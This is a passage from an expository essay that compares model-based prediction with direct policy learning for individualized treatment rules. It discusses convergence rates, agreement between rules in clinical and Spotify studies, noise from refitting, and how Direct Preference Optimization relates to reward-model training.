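With a correct linear model, δ shrinks like 1/√n, so Ana's regret shrinks like n^(−(1+α)/2). The margin condition helps Ben too, because rules that are clearly bad become easier to reject, but it helps him less. Hu and colleagues prove these rates, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Margin exponent α | Direct search | Prediction with a correct model |
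|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/2) |

With 10,000 patients and α = 1, n^(−2/3) is about 0.002 and n^(−1) is 0.0001.

Hu and colleagues' simplest example has one characteristic, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect changes linearly with that characteristic at a known slope, and the analyst has to find where it crosses zero. They simulated 500 datasets at each of many sample sizes n, from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell roughly as n^(−1.02) when they located the crossing by regression and as n^(−0.67) when they searched for the best cut-off directly.

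A rough calculation explains the gap. Moving the cut-off a distance t from the right place lowers the true value by about t², because it affects a share of cases proportional to t, each with an effect of at most t. Only the cases between the two cut-offs affect the difference in their estimated values, so the sampling error in that difference is about √(t/n). The search can't reliably distinguish the two cut-offs until t² exceeds √(t/n), which happens at t of about n^(−1/3), so its regret is about n^(−2/3). Regression uses every case to fit the line, including those far from the crossing, so it finds the crossing to within about 1/√n and has a regret of about 1/n.

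Ana can learn about patients near the threshold from far-away cases only by relying on the straight line. That helps her here, but if the line is wrong, what she learns is wrong too, which is why far-away cases were harmful in the three-group trial. Prediction achieves a better rate than the direct method by assuming more. Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than the direct one if it assumes only that the best rule lies in Π.

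Hu and colleagues' analysis requires records that show the outcome of every option, as traffic data can for roads that a driver didn't take. A patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment given, and they leave such partial data for future work. The margin argument still applies to patients, because it depends only on how accurate τ̂ is, but the exact comparison of rates may not apply.

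Hu and colleagues also tested both approaches on a harder problem, finding the cheapest path across a 5-by-5 grid whose 40 road segments had costs that depended on five conditions. An exact search was infeasible for the direct method, so they used an established approximation. Prediction did better when the regression included the correct polynomial terms. The direct method did better when the regression included only linear terms, although its regret could still be large. With a flexible kernel regression, which can approximate most smooth curves, prediction again did better, and its regret was only slightly above that of the correct model.

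A flexible regression needs more data when there are many characteristics. For an effect with two derivatives and α = 1, Hu and colleagues' rate for such a regression is n^(−2/3) with two characteristics but only n^(−2/7) with ten. The second rate is slower than the 1/√n that Ben can guarantee relative to the best rule in a simple set. But the two guarantees aren't directly comparable. As Kato points out, the class of all effects with a given smoothness has infinite VC dimension, so Ben's bound doesn't cover the rules Ana is considering.

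Other results in favour of prediction also depend on a good model. According to Athey and Wager, Hirano and Porter showed in 2009 that applying a cut-off to an efficient estimate of the effect gives the lowest possible worst-case regret in large samples, if an analyst can estimate the effect to within about 1/√n. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar optimality result by Bonvini and colleagues for estimators that add a further regression on the effect, but it assumes that this regression is well specified.

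### Decisions that vary continuously

Because treatment is a yes-or-no choice, a small error in an estimated effect usually changes nothing. It always matters a little when the decision is a quantity, such as how much stock to order. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three methods for such decisions:

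- **Estimate-then-optimise** fits a model of the uncertain quantity, such as demand, by maximum likelihood, and then makes the best decision under that model.
- **Integrated estimation and optimisation** uses the same model, but picks the parameters whose recommended decisions would have cost least on the past data.
- **Sample average approximation** has no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the past data.

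If the model is well specified, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so Elmachtoub and colleagues compare the whole distribution of regret at that scale. Estimate-then-optimise has the stochastically smallest regret, meaning that its regret is no more likely than the others' to exceed any given level. The model-free method comes last. Estimate-then-optimise does best because regret near the best decision is roughly proportional to the squared error in the parameters, and maximum likelihood estimates those parameters as precisely as possible in large samples.

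If the model is misspecified, the ranking reverses. The model-free method's regret still goes to zero, but the regret of the other two can level off above zero, with estimate-then-optimise's regret at least as high as the integrated method's.

A newsagent who loses as much on each unsold paper as on each missed sale should stock the median daily demand. If demand follows a normal distribution, the median equals the mean, and maximum likelihood estimates it by averaging past daily demand. Minimising past cost uses the sample median instead. In large samples, the sample median's squared error is about 57% higher than the average's, so this method needs about 57% more days of data to do equally well. But if a few very busy days pull the mean up to 100 while the median is 70, the newsagent who assumes a normal distribution will keep ordering about 100 papers however much data comes in, whereas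 minimising past cost will bring the order close to 70 as data accumulates.

The ranking under a correct model is a large-sample result. It requires that expected costs are smooth, that the model has a fixed number of parameters which the data can determine, and that the cost of every decision is known once demand is known. Elmachtoub and colleagues saw similar patterns in experiments with smaller samples. They also extend the theory to decisions that depend on case characteristics. They leave the model-free method out of that extension because, without restrictions, the method could memorise the best decision for each past case.

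### Models large enough to memorise the data

Large neural networks can memorise in this way. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when such networks learn from logged decisions, where each record shows the outcome of only one action.

Suppose a patient in a fifty-fifty trial would score 0.6 with a drug and 0.5 without it. With inverse-propensity scores, Ben's objective counts the recorded outcome twice if his rule chooses the action the patient received, and counts nothing otherwise. If the patient got the drug, the rule adds 1.2 to the objective by giving it. If not, the rule adds 1.0 by withholding it. The objective is therefore highest when the rule repeats the random assignment. A network with enough capacity can do this for every patient, but a small tree has to treat everyone in a leaf alike,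 and averaging over the leaf shows which action is better.

Regression on outcomes doesn't have this problem. A model that predicts 0.6 with the drug and 0.5 without it fits the record perfectly whichever treatment the coin assigned. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call such an objective *action-stable*, meaning that one prediction is optimal no matter which action was logged.

An unstable objective provably causes regret even on the training cases. With two actions, this regret is at least the probability of the rarer action times the average size of the effect, counting only cases where the objective is unstable. In a fifty-fifty trial where all scores are positive, this minimum is half the average effect size, which is what a doctor would lose by tossing a coin for each patient. More even randomisation, which normally makes effects easier to estimate, raises the minimum.

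For new cases, their proof covers only a simple rule that copies the decision for the nearest training case. In some problems without noise, that rule stays far from optimal however much data it has, while nearest-neighbour regression on outcomes finds the best policy. They conjecture that neural networks have similar limits, and their experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks with 512 hidden units on 100 simulated cases, then redrew the logged actions 20 times with the cases and potential rewards fixed. The directly learned policies changed substantially with each draw, while those based on regression did not.

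Subtracting a baseline from the outcomes can remove the instability. With a baseline of 0.55, the patient's scores become 0.05 with the drug and −0.05 without it, so giving the drug maximises the objective whatever the result of the toss. But the baseline must lie between the two outcomes for every patient, and finding one is generally as hard as predicting the outcomes. An exception is a task where the right action always earns 1 and every other action earns 0. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built one from CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, by rewarding the choice of the correct label. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward made direct learning stable. Adding 0.1 instead left the best action unchanged but made the objective unstable, and regret was much higher.

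Doubly robust scores don't easily avoid overfitting. If the outcome model fits every record exactly, it leaves no errors to correct, and the method reduces to ordinary prediction. Cross-fitting restores the correction, but also the chance variation in each patient's score, which a sufficiently flexible rule can fit.

### Why the results can all be true

Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that 1/√n is the best possible rate, and Hu and colleagues prove a rate of 1/n. The rates differ because the two proofs take the worst case over different sets of populations. For a trial with n patients, a very hard population is one where effects are about 1/√n. These effects are too small for the trial to reveal their sign reliably, but large enough that each mistake worsens the outcome by about 1/√n. With four times as many patients, an equally hard population has effects half as large. The margin condition excludes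 this sequence of populations, whose effects shrink as n grows.

Hu and colleagues argue that their faster rates better describe practice, because a real problem stays the same as data accumulate. This is reasonable, but an analyst with one modest trial of a drug whose effects are mostly tiny may still be in the hard case. Rates for learning a policy directly also depend on whether the analysis takes the worst case over many populations or fixes one. Athey and Wager note that Luedtke and Chambaz obtained rates faster than 1/√n for policy learning by considering one population at a time.

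Prediction's advantage also depends on a correct effect model, and this matters more as the sample grows. As more patients enrol in the three-group trial, Ana's regret levels off at a third of a point, while Ben's approaches zero. With few patients, chance errors may matter more than the model's permanent error, so a slightly wrong model that uses all the data can still be the better choice.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' results concern rule classes so large that the direct route's guarantee is uninformative, because √(VC/n) isn't small when the rules can fit any pattern in the data. For small classes, they cite 1/√n guarantees for both routes, though prediction again needs a correct model. They also think direct learning may do better when models are small and misspecified, when confounding is hidden, when some actions never appear in the log, or when actions are continuous.

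## Whether the two routes treat the same people

The guarantees so far concern average outcomes, but a patient cares about their own treatment decision. Two rules can be equally good on average without treating the same people. In the first simulated trial, Ana's and Ben's rules had almost identical estimated values but treated some patients differently.

### Measuring agreement

Decision agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. Two rules that each pick 90% of patients at random will agree on 82% of them: the 81% whom both treat and the 1% whom neither treats. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

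κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

If the two rules treat shares t₁ and t₂ of patients, c is t₁t₂ + (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Human versus AI in audiological practice* uses the Landis and Koch scale to compare ChatGPT's treatment choices with doctors'. On that scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect".

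Kappa can also mislead when both rules treat nearly everyone. If one rule treats everyone and the other treats 98% of patients, they agree on 98% of patients, but kappa is zero because chance alone would produce the same agreement. For this reason, *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention*, which compares nine risk scores for deciding who should get statins, reports kappa alongside other measures, such as the overlap between the groups that two scores select.

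### How rules can disagree at no cost

In the earlier formula V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)], the first term is the same for every rule, so it cancels when we subtract one rule's value from another's:

V(π₁) − V(π₂) = E[τ(X)(π₁(X) − π₂(X))].

The inner bracket is zero for any patient on whom the rules agree. A patient whom only the first rule treats adds τ(x) to the gap, and a patient whom only the second treats subtracts τ(x). Grolleau, Petit and Porcher (2022), in *A comprehensive framework for the evaluation of individual treatment rules*, use this identity to compare a rule with usual care, which they describe by each patient's current probability of being treated. They point out that rules often recommend what doctors would have done anyway, so the expected gain is small and a trial of the rule needs a very large sample.

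Suppose two rules disagree about 400 patients out of 1,000. If the treatment changes none of those patients' scores by more than 0.01, the rules' values differ by at most 0.004 and the disagreement hardly matters. But the values could also be equal because large effects cancel out. For example, the first rule might treat 200 patients who would each gain a full point, while the second treats a different 200 who would each gain the same. Each of the 400 patients then gains or misses a full point depending on which rule the hospital adopts.

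Effects can cancel like this only if both rules are poor. When two rules disagree about a patient, one of them is wrong and loses a benefit equal to the size of that patient's effect. The sizes of these effects therefore add up to no more than the sum of the two rules' regrets against the best possible rule. In the second case above, each rule has a regret of 0.2 points per person, because it misses 200 patients who would have gained a point. Two nearly optimal rules can disagree widely only about patients for whom the choice makes little difference.

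### Twenty-two methods on two trials

Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* They applied 22 methods to data from two large randomised trials. The International Stroke Trial tested aspirin in 19,435 patients, and the outcome was being alive and independent after six months. CRASH-3 tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 9,072 patients with traumatic brain injury, and the outcome was not dying of the injury. The methods used 19 patient characteristics in the first trial and six in the second. Bouvier and colleagues trained each method on two-thirds of the data, splitting by hospital, and evaluated the rules on the rest.

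Twenty of the methods predict effects first. Fifteen of these combine five standard recipes for estimating effects with three kinds of regression: logistic regression, random forests and cross-fitted random forests. The other five are:

- the causal forest;
- PATH, which predicts each patient's risk and lets the effect vary with it;
- virtual twins, which predicts each patient's outcome under both treatments and then fits a tree to the difference;
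- A-learning and the modified covariate method, two closely related ways to fit a score whose sign indicates whether treatment helps.

Only two methods learn the rule directly. *Outcome-weighted learning* trains a classifier to predict which treatment each patient received, giving more weight to patients who did well. *Contrast-weighted learning* bases its weights on comparisons between pairs of patients.

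The table gives results for some of these methods on the held-out patients. Values are the estimated share of patients with a good outcome.

| Rule | Route | Stroke: treated | Stroke: value | Brain injury: treated | Brain injury: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | | 0% | 0.380 | 0% | 0.802 |
| Treat everybody | | 100% | 0.396 | 100% | 0.819 |
| Two logistic regressions | Prediction | 56.7% | 0.388 | 79.8% | 0.818 |
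| Two random forests | Prediction | 51.5% | 0.390 | 51.4% | 0.805 |
| PATH | Prediction | 72.3% | 0.394 | 97.9% | 0.820 |
| Causal forest | Prediction | 89.9% | 0.397 | 90.5% | 0.817 |
| A-learning | Prediction | 50.1% | 0.419 | 50.3% | 0.859 |
| Outcome-weighted learning | Direct | 89.8% | 0.399 | 100% | 0.819 |
| Contrast-weighted learning | Direct | 11.4% | 0.400 | 0% | 0.802 |

Bouvier and colleagues measured agreement with kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no decisions. The two measures gave similar results. In the stroke trial, the five methods based on logistic regression agreed well with one another, with coefficients from 0.77 to 1. The methods based on random forests agreed moderately or strongly with one another, but less with the logistic ones. A-learning and the modified covariate method produced the same rule. Most other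 pairs were almost uncorrelated. The pattern in CRASH-3 was similar, and Bouvier and colleagues conclude that the methods are not interchangeable.

The widest disagreement in the study is between the two direct methods, so the study doesn't show that methods from different routes disagree more than methods from the same route. The share of patients each rule treats limits how often two rules can agree. In the stroke trial, one direct method treats 89.8% of patients and the other 11.4%, so they can agree on at most 21.6%. In CRASH-3, they agree on nobody. Outcome-weighted learning, one of the direct methods, is much closer to some prediction methods. It agrees with the causal forest on at least 79.7% of stroke patients and with PATH on 97.9% of brain-injury patients. Much of that agreement is trivial because all of these rules treat nearly everyone. Still, the choice of route clearly isn't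 what separates the rules here, and two methods are too few to represent direct policy learning in general.

Most of the values are close together, and Bouvier and colleagues suggest that the effects may vary too little to support a useful rule. A statistical test found no significant variation in aspirin's effect, and letting the effect depend on patients' characteristics accounted for only 0.7% of the model's predictive information. The values are also imprecise. If aspirin helped every stroke patient equally, by the average of 1.6 percentage points, outcome-weighted learning's rule would do better than contrast-weighted learning's by about 1.25 points, or 12 to 13 more good outcomes per 1,000 patients, because it treats many more people. The trial's estimates put contrast-weighted learning's rule ahead by 0.1 points, but each value has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the trial can't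 exclude a 1.25-point advantage for outcome-weighted learning.

The CRASH-3 figures for A-learning and the modified covariate method, which appear to do much better than the rest, are inconsistent. Among the half of patients whom the A-learning rule treats, the drug reportedly raises survival by 23.6 points. By the identity above, the rule should then beat treating nobody by about 12 points, but its reported value is only 5.7 points higher. An effect of 23.6 points would also be extraordinary for a drug whose average effect is 1.7 points, so these results need checking before anyone relies on them.

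### A direct method that agrees with prediction

A smaller study, *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data* (Zhao, Laber and colleagues, 2019), gives exact agreement figures. It introduces EARL, a direct method that searches for the rule with the best doubly robust scores. EARL replaces the abrupt jump between right and wrong decisions with a smooth penalty to make the search fast. The researchers tested it on records of 274 patients with inflammatory bowel disease in Rhode Island. Doctors had given 32 of them "top-down" therapy, which starts with aggressive drugs to prevent later complications, and the other 242 "step-up" therapy, which moves to more toxic drugs only as the disease requires.

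EARL and outcome-weighted learning, which learn the treatment rule directly, recommended top-down therapy for 161 and 225 patients. Q-learning, which fits a regression of the outcome and picks the treatment with the better prediction, recommended it for 145. Estimated disease activity after two years, where lower is better, was 1.75 under both direct rules, 1.80 under Q-learning, and 2.24 under the treatments patients actually received.

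Zhao and colleagues report the agreement between each pair of rules, and the kappas below follow from the number of patients each rule treats.

| Pair of rules | Routes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARL and Q-learning | Direct and prediction | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| EARL and outcome-weighted learning | Both direct | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Outcome-weighted learning and Q-learning | Direct and prediction | 57.7% | 0.12 |
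| EARL with logistic and with exponential penalty | Both direct | 58.8% | 0 |

EARL agrees far more with Q-learning than with outcome-weighted learning, the other direct method. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues built EARL's scores from a linear outcome regression, the kind of model Q-learning relies on entirely, whereas outcome-weighted learning uses no outcome model. As with the logistic and forest methods in the stroke trial, rules seem to agree when their methods share components.

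The last row compares two versions of EARL that differ only in the shape of the penalty. The paper's text gives 161 top-down recommendations for every version, but its agreement figures imply that the exponential version recommends top-down therapy for all 274 patients. That version matches the treatment patients actually received in 11.7% of cases, exactly the share who had top-down therapy. A technical choice within one method therefore changed the recommendation for 113 people. All of these results depend on the 32 patients who had top-down therapy, so the estimated values are fragile too.

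### Four playlist systems and 770 million records

The Spotify study mentioned earlier, *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, 2020), shows the opposite pattern, in which two rules treat almost the same proportions of people but have different values. In the experiment, each time a user selected a playlist, Spotify randomly chose one of four systems to build it. The existing system handled 86.68% of the 770 million cases, and three new systems handled 4.44% each. The goal was to use five characteristics, such as country and subscription type, to pick the system that would lead each user to stream the most songs.

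They trained three kinds of decision tree. One predicted outcomes (streams under each system), another predicted effects (the gain over the existing system), and the third learned the assignment directly, as a weighted classification problem. On data held out from training, the directly learned assignments increased streams by 3.71% over the existing system, compared with 2.88% for predicting outcomes and 2.78% for predicting effects. They describe the direct method's advantage as 28%, which compares its gain with the gain from predicting outcomes. Total streams were only about 0.8% higher than with outcome prediction.

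The effect tree had the smallest error in predicting effects, as theory would suggest, but led to the fewest streams. The share of users it assigned to each system was within 0.4 percentage points of the direct tree's share. Since the two rules had different values, they must have assigned many individual users to different systems. Fernández-Loría and colleagues report the gap in value but not how many users the two rules treated differently.

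The direct method's lead over the prediction methods shrank with random forests, which vary less by chance than single trees, and its lead over outcome prediction was no longer statistically significant. The three approaches performed about equally when the trees could use only one or two characteristics. Some of the difference between the routes therefore seems to come from chance errors in large trees, even with 770 million records.

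### Newer evidence

Recent studies suggest that the wide disagreement in the medical trials reflects weak signals. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, applied 17 effect-prediction methods to the International Stroke Trial and to a Chinese trial of aspirin with 21,106 stroke patients. In the training data, patients whom a model predicted aspirin would harm did worse with aspirin than without it, but this pattern disappeared in the held-out patients. The result was the same when Chen and colleagues repeated the random split 100 or 1,000 times, and when they trained on one trial and tested on the other. More complex models separated the patients more sharply in training but did no better on new patients. If each method's predicted effects are largely noise, there is little reason to expect their rules to agree.

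Methods agree much better when the effects are strong and the data are simulated. In the three-group simulations of *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025), three common effect-prediction methods had average kappas above 0.8 with the truly best treatment, so they must also have agreed fairly well with one another. In the simulations of *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026), outcome-weighted learning and Q-learning each chose the best treatment for about 83% of patients, so they must have agreed on at least 66%. Q-learning's accuracy was stable across sample sizes, but outcome-weighted learning became less stable as the sample shrank.

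Large online experiments have the same difficulty. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) analyses an experiment with about 20 million users that tested making a recommender system favour newer titles. The estimated effects were very noisy, even with the users divided into only 100 groups. Smoothing the estimates across neighbouring groups showed larger gains for highly engaged users and for newer users. Four different smoothing methods produced this pattern, and a policy based on the smoothed estimates significantly outperformed both treating everyone and treating no one.

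### How much of the disagreement is noise

If Ana repeated her analysis on another 1,000 patients from the same population, she would get a somewhat different rule. Her new rule might disagree with her old one as much as it does with Ben's. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) calls this kind of variation *individual-level prediction instability*, the difference between a model's prediction for a person and that of another model the analyst could have obtained from a similar dataset. To attribute disagreement to the choice of route, researchers therefore need to refit each method on resampled data as a control and measure how often each method's own rules differ.

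The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that, over many samples, Ana's method treats a particular patient in a share a of refits and Ben's method does so in a share b. If Ana and Ben use separate samples, they disagree about this patient with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two of Ana's own refits disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two of Ben's with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreement rates from the first probability leaves

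(a − b)².

The choice of method explains only the disagreement beyond what refitting the same method produces on average. If Ana's method recommends treating a patient in 60% of refits and Ben's does in 50%, independent refits of the two methods disagree about that patient 50% of the time. Two refits of Ana's method disagree 48% of the time and two of Ben's 50%, which averages 49%, so the difference between the methods accounts for only 1 percentage point of the disagreement.

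None of the three main comparisons included this control. Bouvier and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples to calculate standard errors for the performance measures, but did not use them to check whether a refitted method would treat the same patients. Zhao and colleagues trained on 500 simulated datasets at each sample size, but compared the rules' values, not their decisions. The Spotify study refitted its models in ten-fold cross-validation, but did not report whether the refitted models made the same decisions for individual users. Those decisions may have differed, since one of the new systems had the best average result in six folds and a different system did in the other four. Chen and colleagues came closest with their repeated splits, but they examined how well predicted effects held up, not how often the recommended treatment changed. It is therefore unknown how much of the published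 disagreement between the routes is more than noise.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) refits each model 100 times on samples of 500 or 5,000 patients from a large heart-attack trial and compares the risk predictions for a fixed set of 10,000 other patients. A second test keeps the data the same and changes only the random seed, to isolate the variation that comes from training. The same design would work for treatment rules and for language models trained by different pipelines.

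The more common way to imitate new samples is the bootstrap, which redraws patients from the original data with replacement. This can give the wrong answer for Ben's route. *Inference for Optimal Linear Treatment Regimes in Personalized Decision-making* (2024) explains that the standard bootstrap doesn't correctly reproduce the variation in a linear rule found by direct search. The coefficients of such a rule approach their final values only at the rate n^(−1/3), like the cut-off in the earlier threshold example. A modified bootstrap corrects this by adjusting the objective that the search maximises. Another option is to draw smaller samples without replacement from a very large dataset, as in the heart-attack study.

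Evidence from a related problem suggests that the noise could be substantial. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) examines models that perform about equally well but select different people for a limited resource. In one setting, where a tenth of the people could receive it, 995 models trained on bootstrapped data selected 994 different sets of recipients on average. A thousand models trained on the same data in a different order selected only 55. Two sets count as different even if they differ by one person, so these counts don't measure how many people would be treated differently.

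### What disagreement means for a patient

When two rules have equal average values, the choice between them may matter a great deal to a patient on whom they disagree, or not at all. Data from a randomised trial can help distinguish these cases without estimating anyone's individual effect. Among the held-out patients whom only Ana's rule would treat, researchers can compare those who got the drug with those who didn't, then do the same for the patients whom only Ben's rule would treat. If the average effect is near zero in both groups, there is no sign that either rule's choice is better for them. If it is clearly positive in both, each rule leaves out people who would benefit, and treating both groups would be better than following either rule. These two group averages are much easier to estimate than individual effects, although benefits and harms within a group can cancel out.

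If two rules lead to about the same measured outcome, the choice between them can depend on other considerations. Zhao and colleagues prefer EARL to outcome-weighted learning because it achieves the same estimated disease activity while giving 64 fewer patients the more intensive therapy, which could spare them side effects. The disease score doesn't include those side effects, so the two rules are equal only on the outcome the researchers chose to measure.

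A hospital that adopts one rule without checking others hides this uncertainty from its patients. Bouvier and colleagues mention a proposal to build rules by several methods and compare them, but think a simpler model, such as PATH or one with a few effects specified in advance, may be better in most cases. Comparing rules could also show when to leave the choice to the doctor, as Gutman and colleagues do for uncertain estimates. A hospital could do this for patients whose recommendation keeps changing when the rules are refitted. However, rules that agree can all be wrong if they are built on the same faulty outcome model.

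## What DPO shares with reward modelling

Whether DPO belongs with Ana's route or Ben's depends on where its loss comes from. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive the loss by rearranging the KL-penalised objective of the reward-model pipeline so that the policy takes the place of the reward.

### From a reward to a policy and back

Fix a prompt x and suppose that we know the reward r(x, y) of every response. The objective is the average of

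r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over responses y from the policy π. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]).

The expression in square brackets would be a policy if its values added up to 1 over all responses. Let Z(x) be their actual sum, and divide by it:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective is now β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy, and the objective for any other policy is lower by exactly β times its divergence from π\*. The probability of each response under π\* is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

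For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π\*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π\*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)).

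Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each recorded preference in terms of the best policy, π\*. The DPO loss replaces the unknown π\* with the policy being trained, and minimising it means looking for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing rewards as policies excludes nothing important. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Rewards that differ only in this way form a family, and each family has one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) equals 1. The theorem allows any policy, but a particular neural network may not be able to represent all of them.

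### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, people prefer B 75% of the time, and β is 1.

With enough data, a reward model learns a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, because σ(ln 3) = 0.75. The formula for π\* then triples B's weight relative to A's, so B has 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 against 0.9 for A. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives B a probability of 0.25.

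DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons. If h is the implicit reward of B minus that of A, the average is

−0.75 log σ(h) − 0.25 log σ(−h),

which is lowest when σ(h) is 0.75, so h is also ln 3. The reference policy's odds on B are 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 1 to 3, which is again a probability of 0.25.

The table compares four policies, with A's reward set to zero.

| Probability of B | DPO loss (lower is better) | Reward minus KL penalty (higher is better) |
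|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0.110 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.182 |
| 0.50 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| 0.75 | 0.860 | −0.367 |

Both columns rank 0.25 first, but the DPO loss ranks 0.50 second, while the penalised reward ranks the reference policy second. The two methods have the same best policy but score the others differently, so they may choose different policies if a model can't represent the best one.

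### Must the best policy favour the preferred response?

In this example, the trained policy still gives A three times as often as B, although three-quarters of judgements favour B. This happens because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. With β at 0.5 the two responses would be equally likely, and with a smaller β the policy would favour B.

According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, DPO and the reward-model pipeline are not equivalent in such cases. Their theorem says that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

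log(π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) > −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) / β.

This is the same as requiring π\* to give the preferred response the higher probability. In the example, the left side is ln(1/9), about −2.20, and the right side is −1.10, so the condition fails, but both methods still end at 0.25. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) state in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two objectives have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds. They place no condition on which response the reference policy favours.

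The discrepancy arises because one step in the proof counts only the records in which B won. Yang and colleagues take a pair that violates the condition, start from π\*, and shift a little probability from the losing response to the winning one. They calculate that this lowers the DPO loss and conclude that π\* can't be the DPO optimum. But in the example, A won a quarter of the comparisons, and the same shift raises the loss on those. Each record's effect on the policy is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward gives to the opposite result. When the implicit reward gives A a 0.25 probability of winning, the effect of B's wins (0.75 × 0.25) is balanced by the opposite effect of A's wins (0.25 × 0.75), so the policy doesn't change.

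The step is valid only if each pair has one fixed winner. The paper's appendix does put DPO's optimum at an infinite log-ratio, which is correct for such labels. But the step does not depend on the violated condition, because with fixed winners, shifting probability towards the winner lowers the loss whichever response the reference policy favours. The same argument would therefore show that the methods are never equivalent. That contradicts the other half of the theorem, whose proof relies on Bradley–Terry labels, under which either response can win.

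Fixed winners have the same effect on a reward model. If B wins every comparison, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for B and A grows, so no finite gap is best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then never gives A, however large β is. In theory, DPO and reward modelling therefore lead to the same policy. Yang and colleagues find a difference because they compare DPO trained on fixed labels with a policy optimised for the true, finite reward.

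The pipelines can still behave differently in practice for another reason. If annotators judge each pair once, every observed preference is 0% or 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise them. They argue that the resulting finite rewards keep the final policy close to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to keep the policy close in this way. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the point and adds that DPO may converge to policies that always give the same response. This problem arises whichever response the reference policy favours.

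Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs in a common dataset violate their condition, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, however good it is. The difference between the two responses' log-probabilities has a standard deviation of about 47, whereas the reward term averages 0.20. At this β, that average corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means that people prefer the winner 50.5% of the time. Either people were almost indifferent between the responses, or the rewards were not on the scale that the theorem assumes.

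Their concern about weak training signals is better founded. If the winner of a pair starts 47 points behind in log-probability, the DPO loss already implies a 99% preference for it by the time the policy finds both responses equally likely. The pair's weight in the gradient has by then fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01. In one experiment, they deliberately spoiled the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. DPO then won 15% to 17% of comparisons, after a correction for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to user queries. A variant of DPO with an added margin won 24% to 28%. A bad reference policy clearly harms DPO. However, the experiment did not include a reward-model pipeline, and the KL penalty would have tied that pipeline to the same bad reference.

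### A regression in the form of a policy

DPO fits a reward without training a separate reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as classification over reward models that have the form of policies. The paper proves that DPO and the pipeline with a separate reward model return the same policy, however few preference pairs there are, if optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the best-fitting policies to lie within the policy class. The policies match because maximum likelihood gives the same answer however the model is written.

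Ana could rewrite her method in this way, using Timoshenko and Waisman's formula, τ = β log(π / (1 − π)), to convert treatment probabilities into effects. She could search over treatment probabilities and keep those whose implied effects best fit the trial data. Her software would then output a treatment rule without a separate effect model, but she would still be estimating effects.

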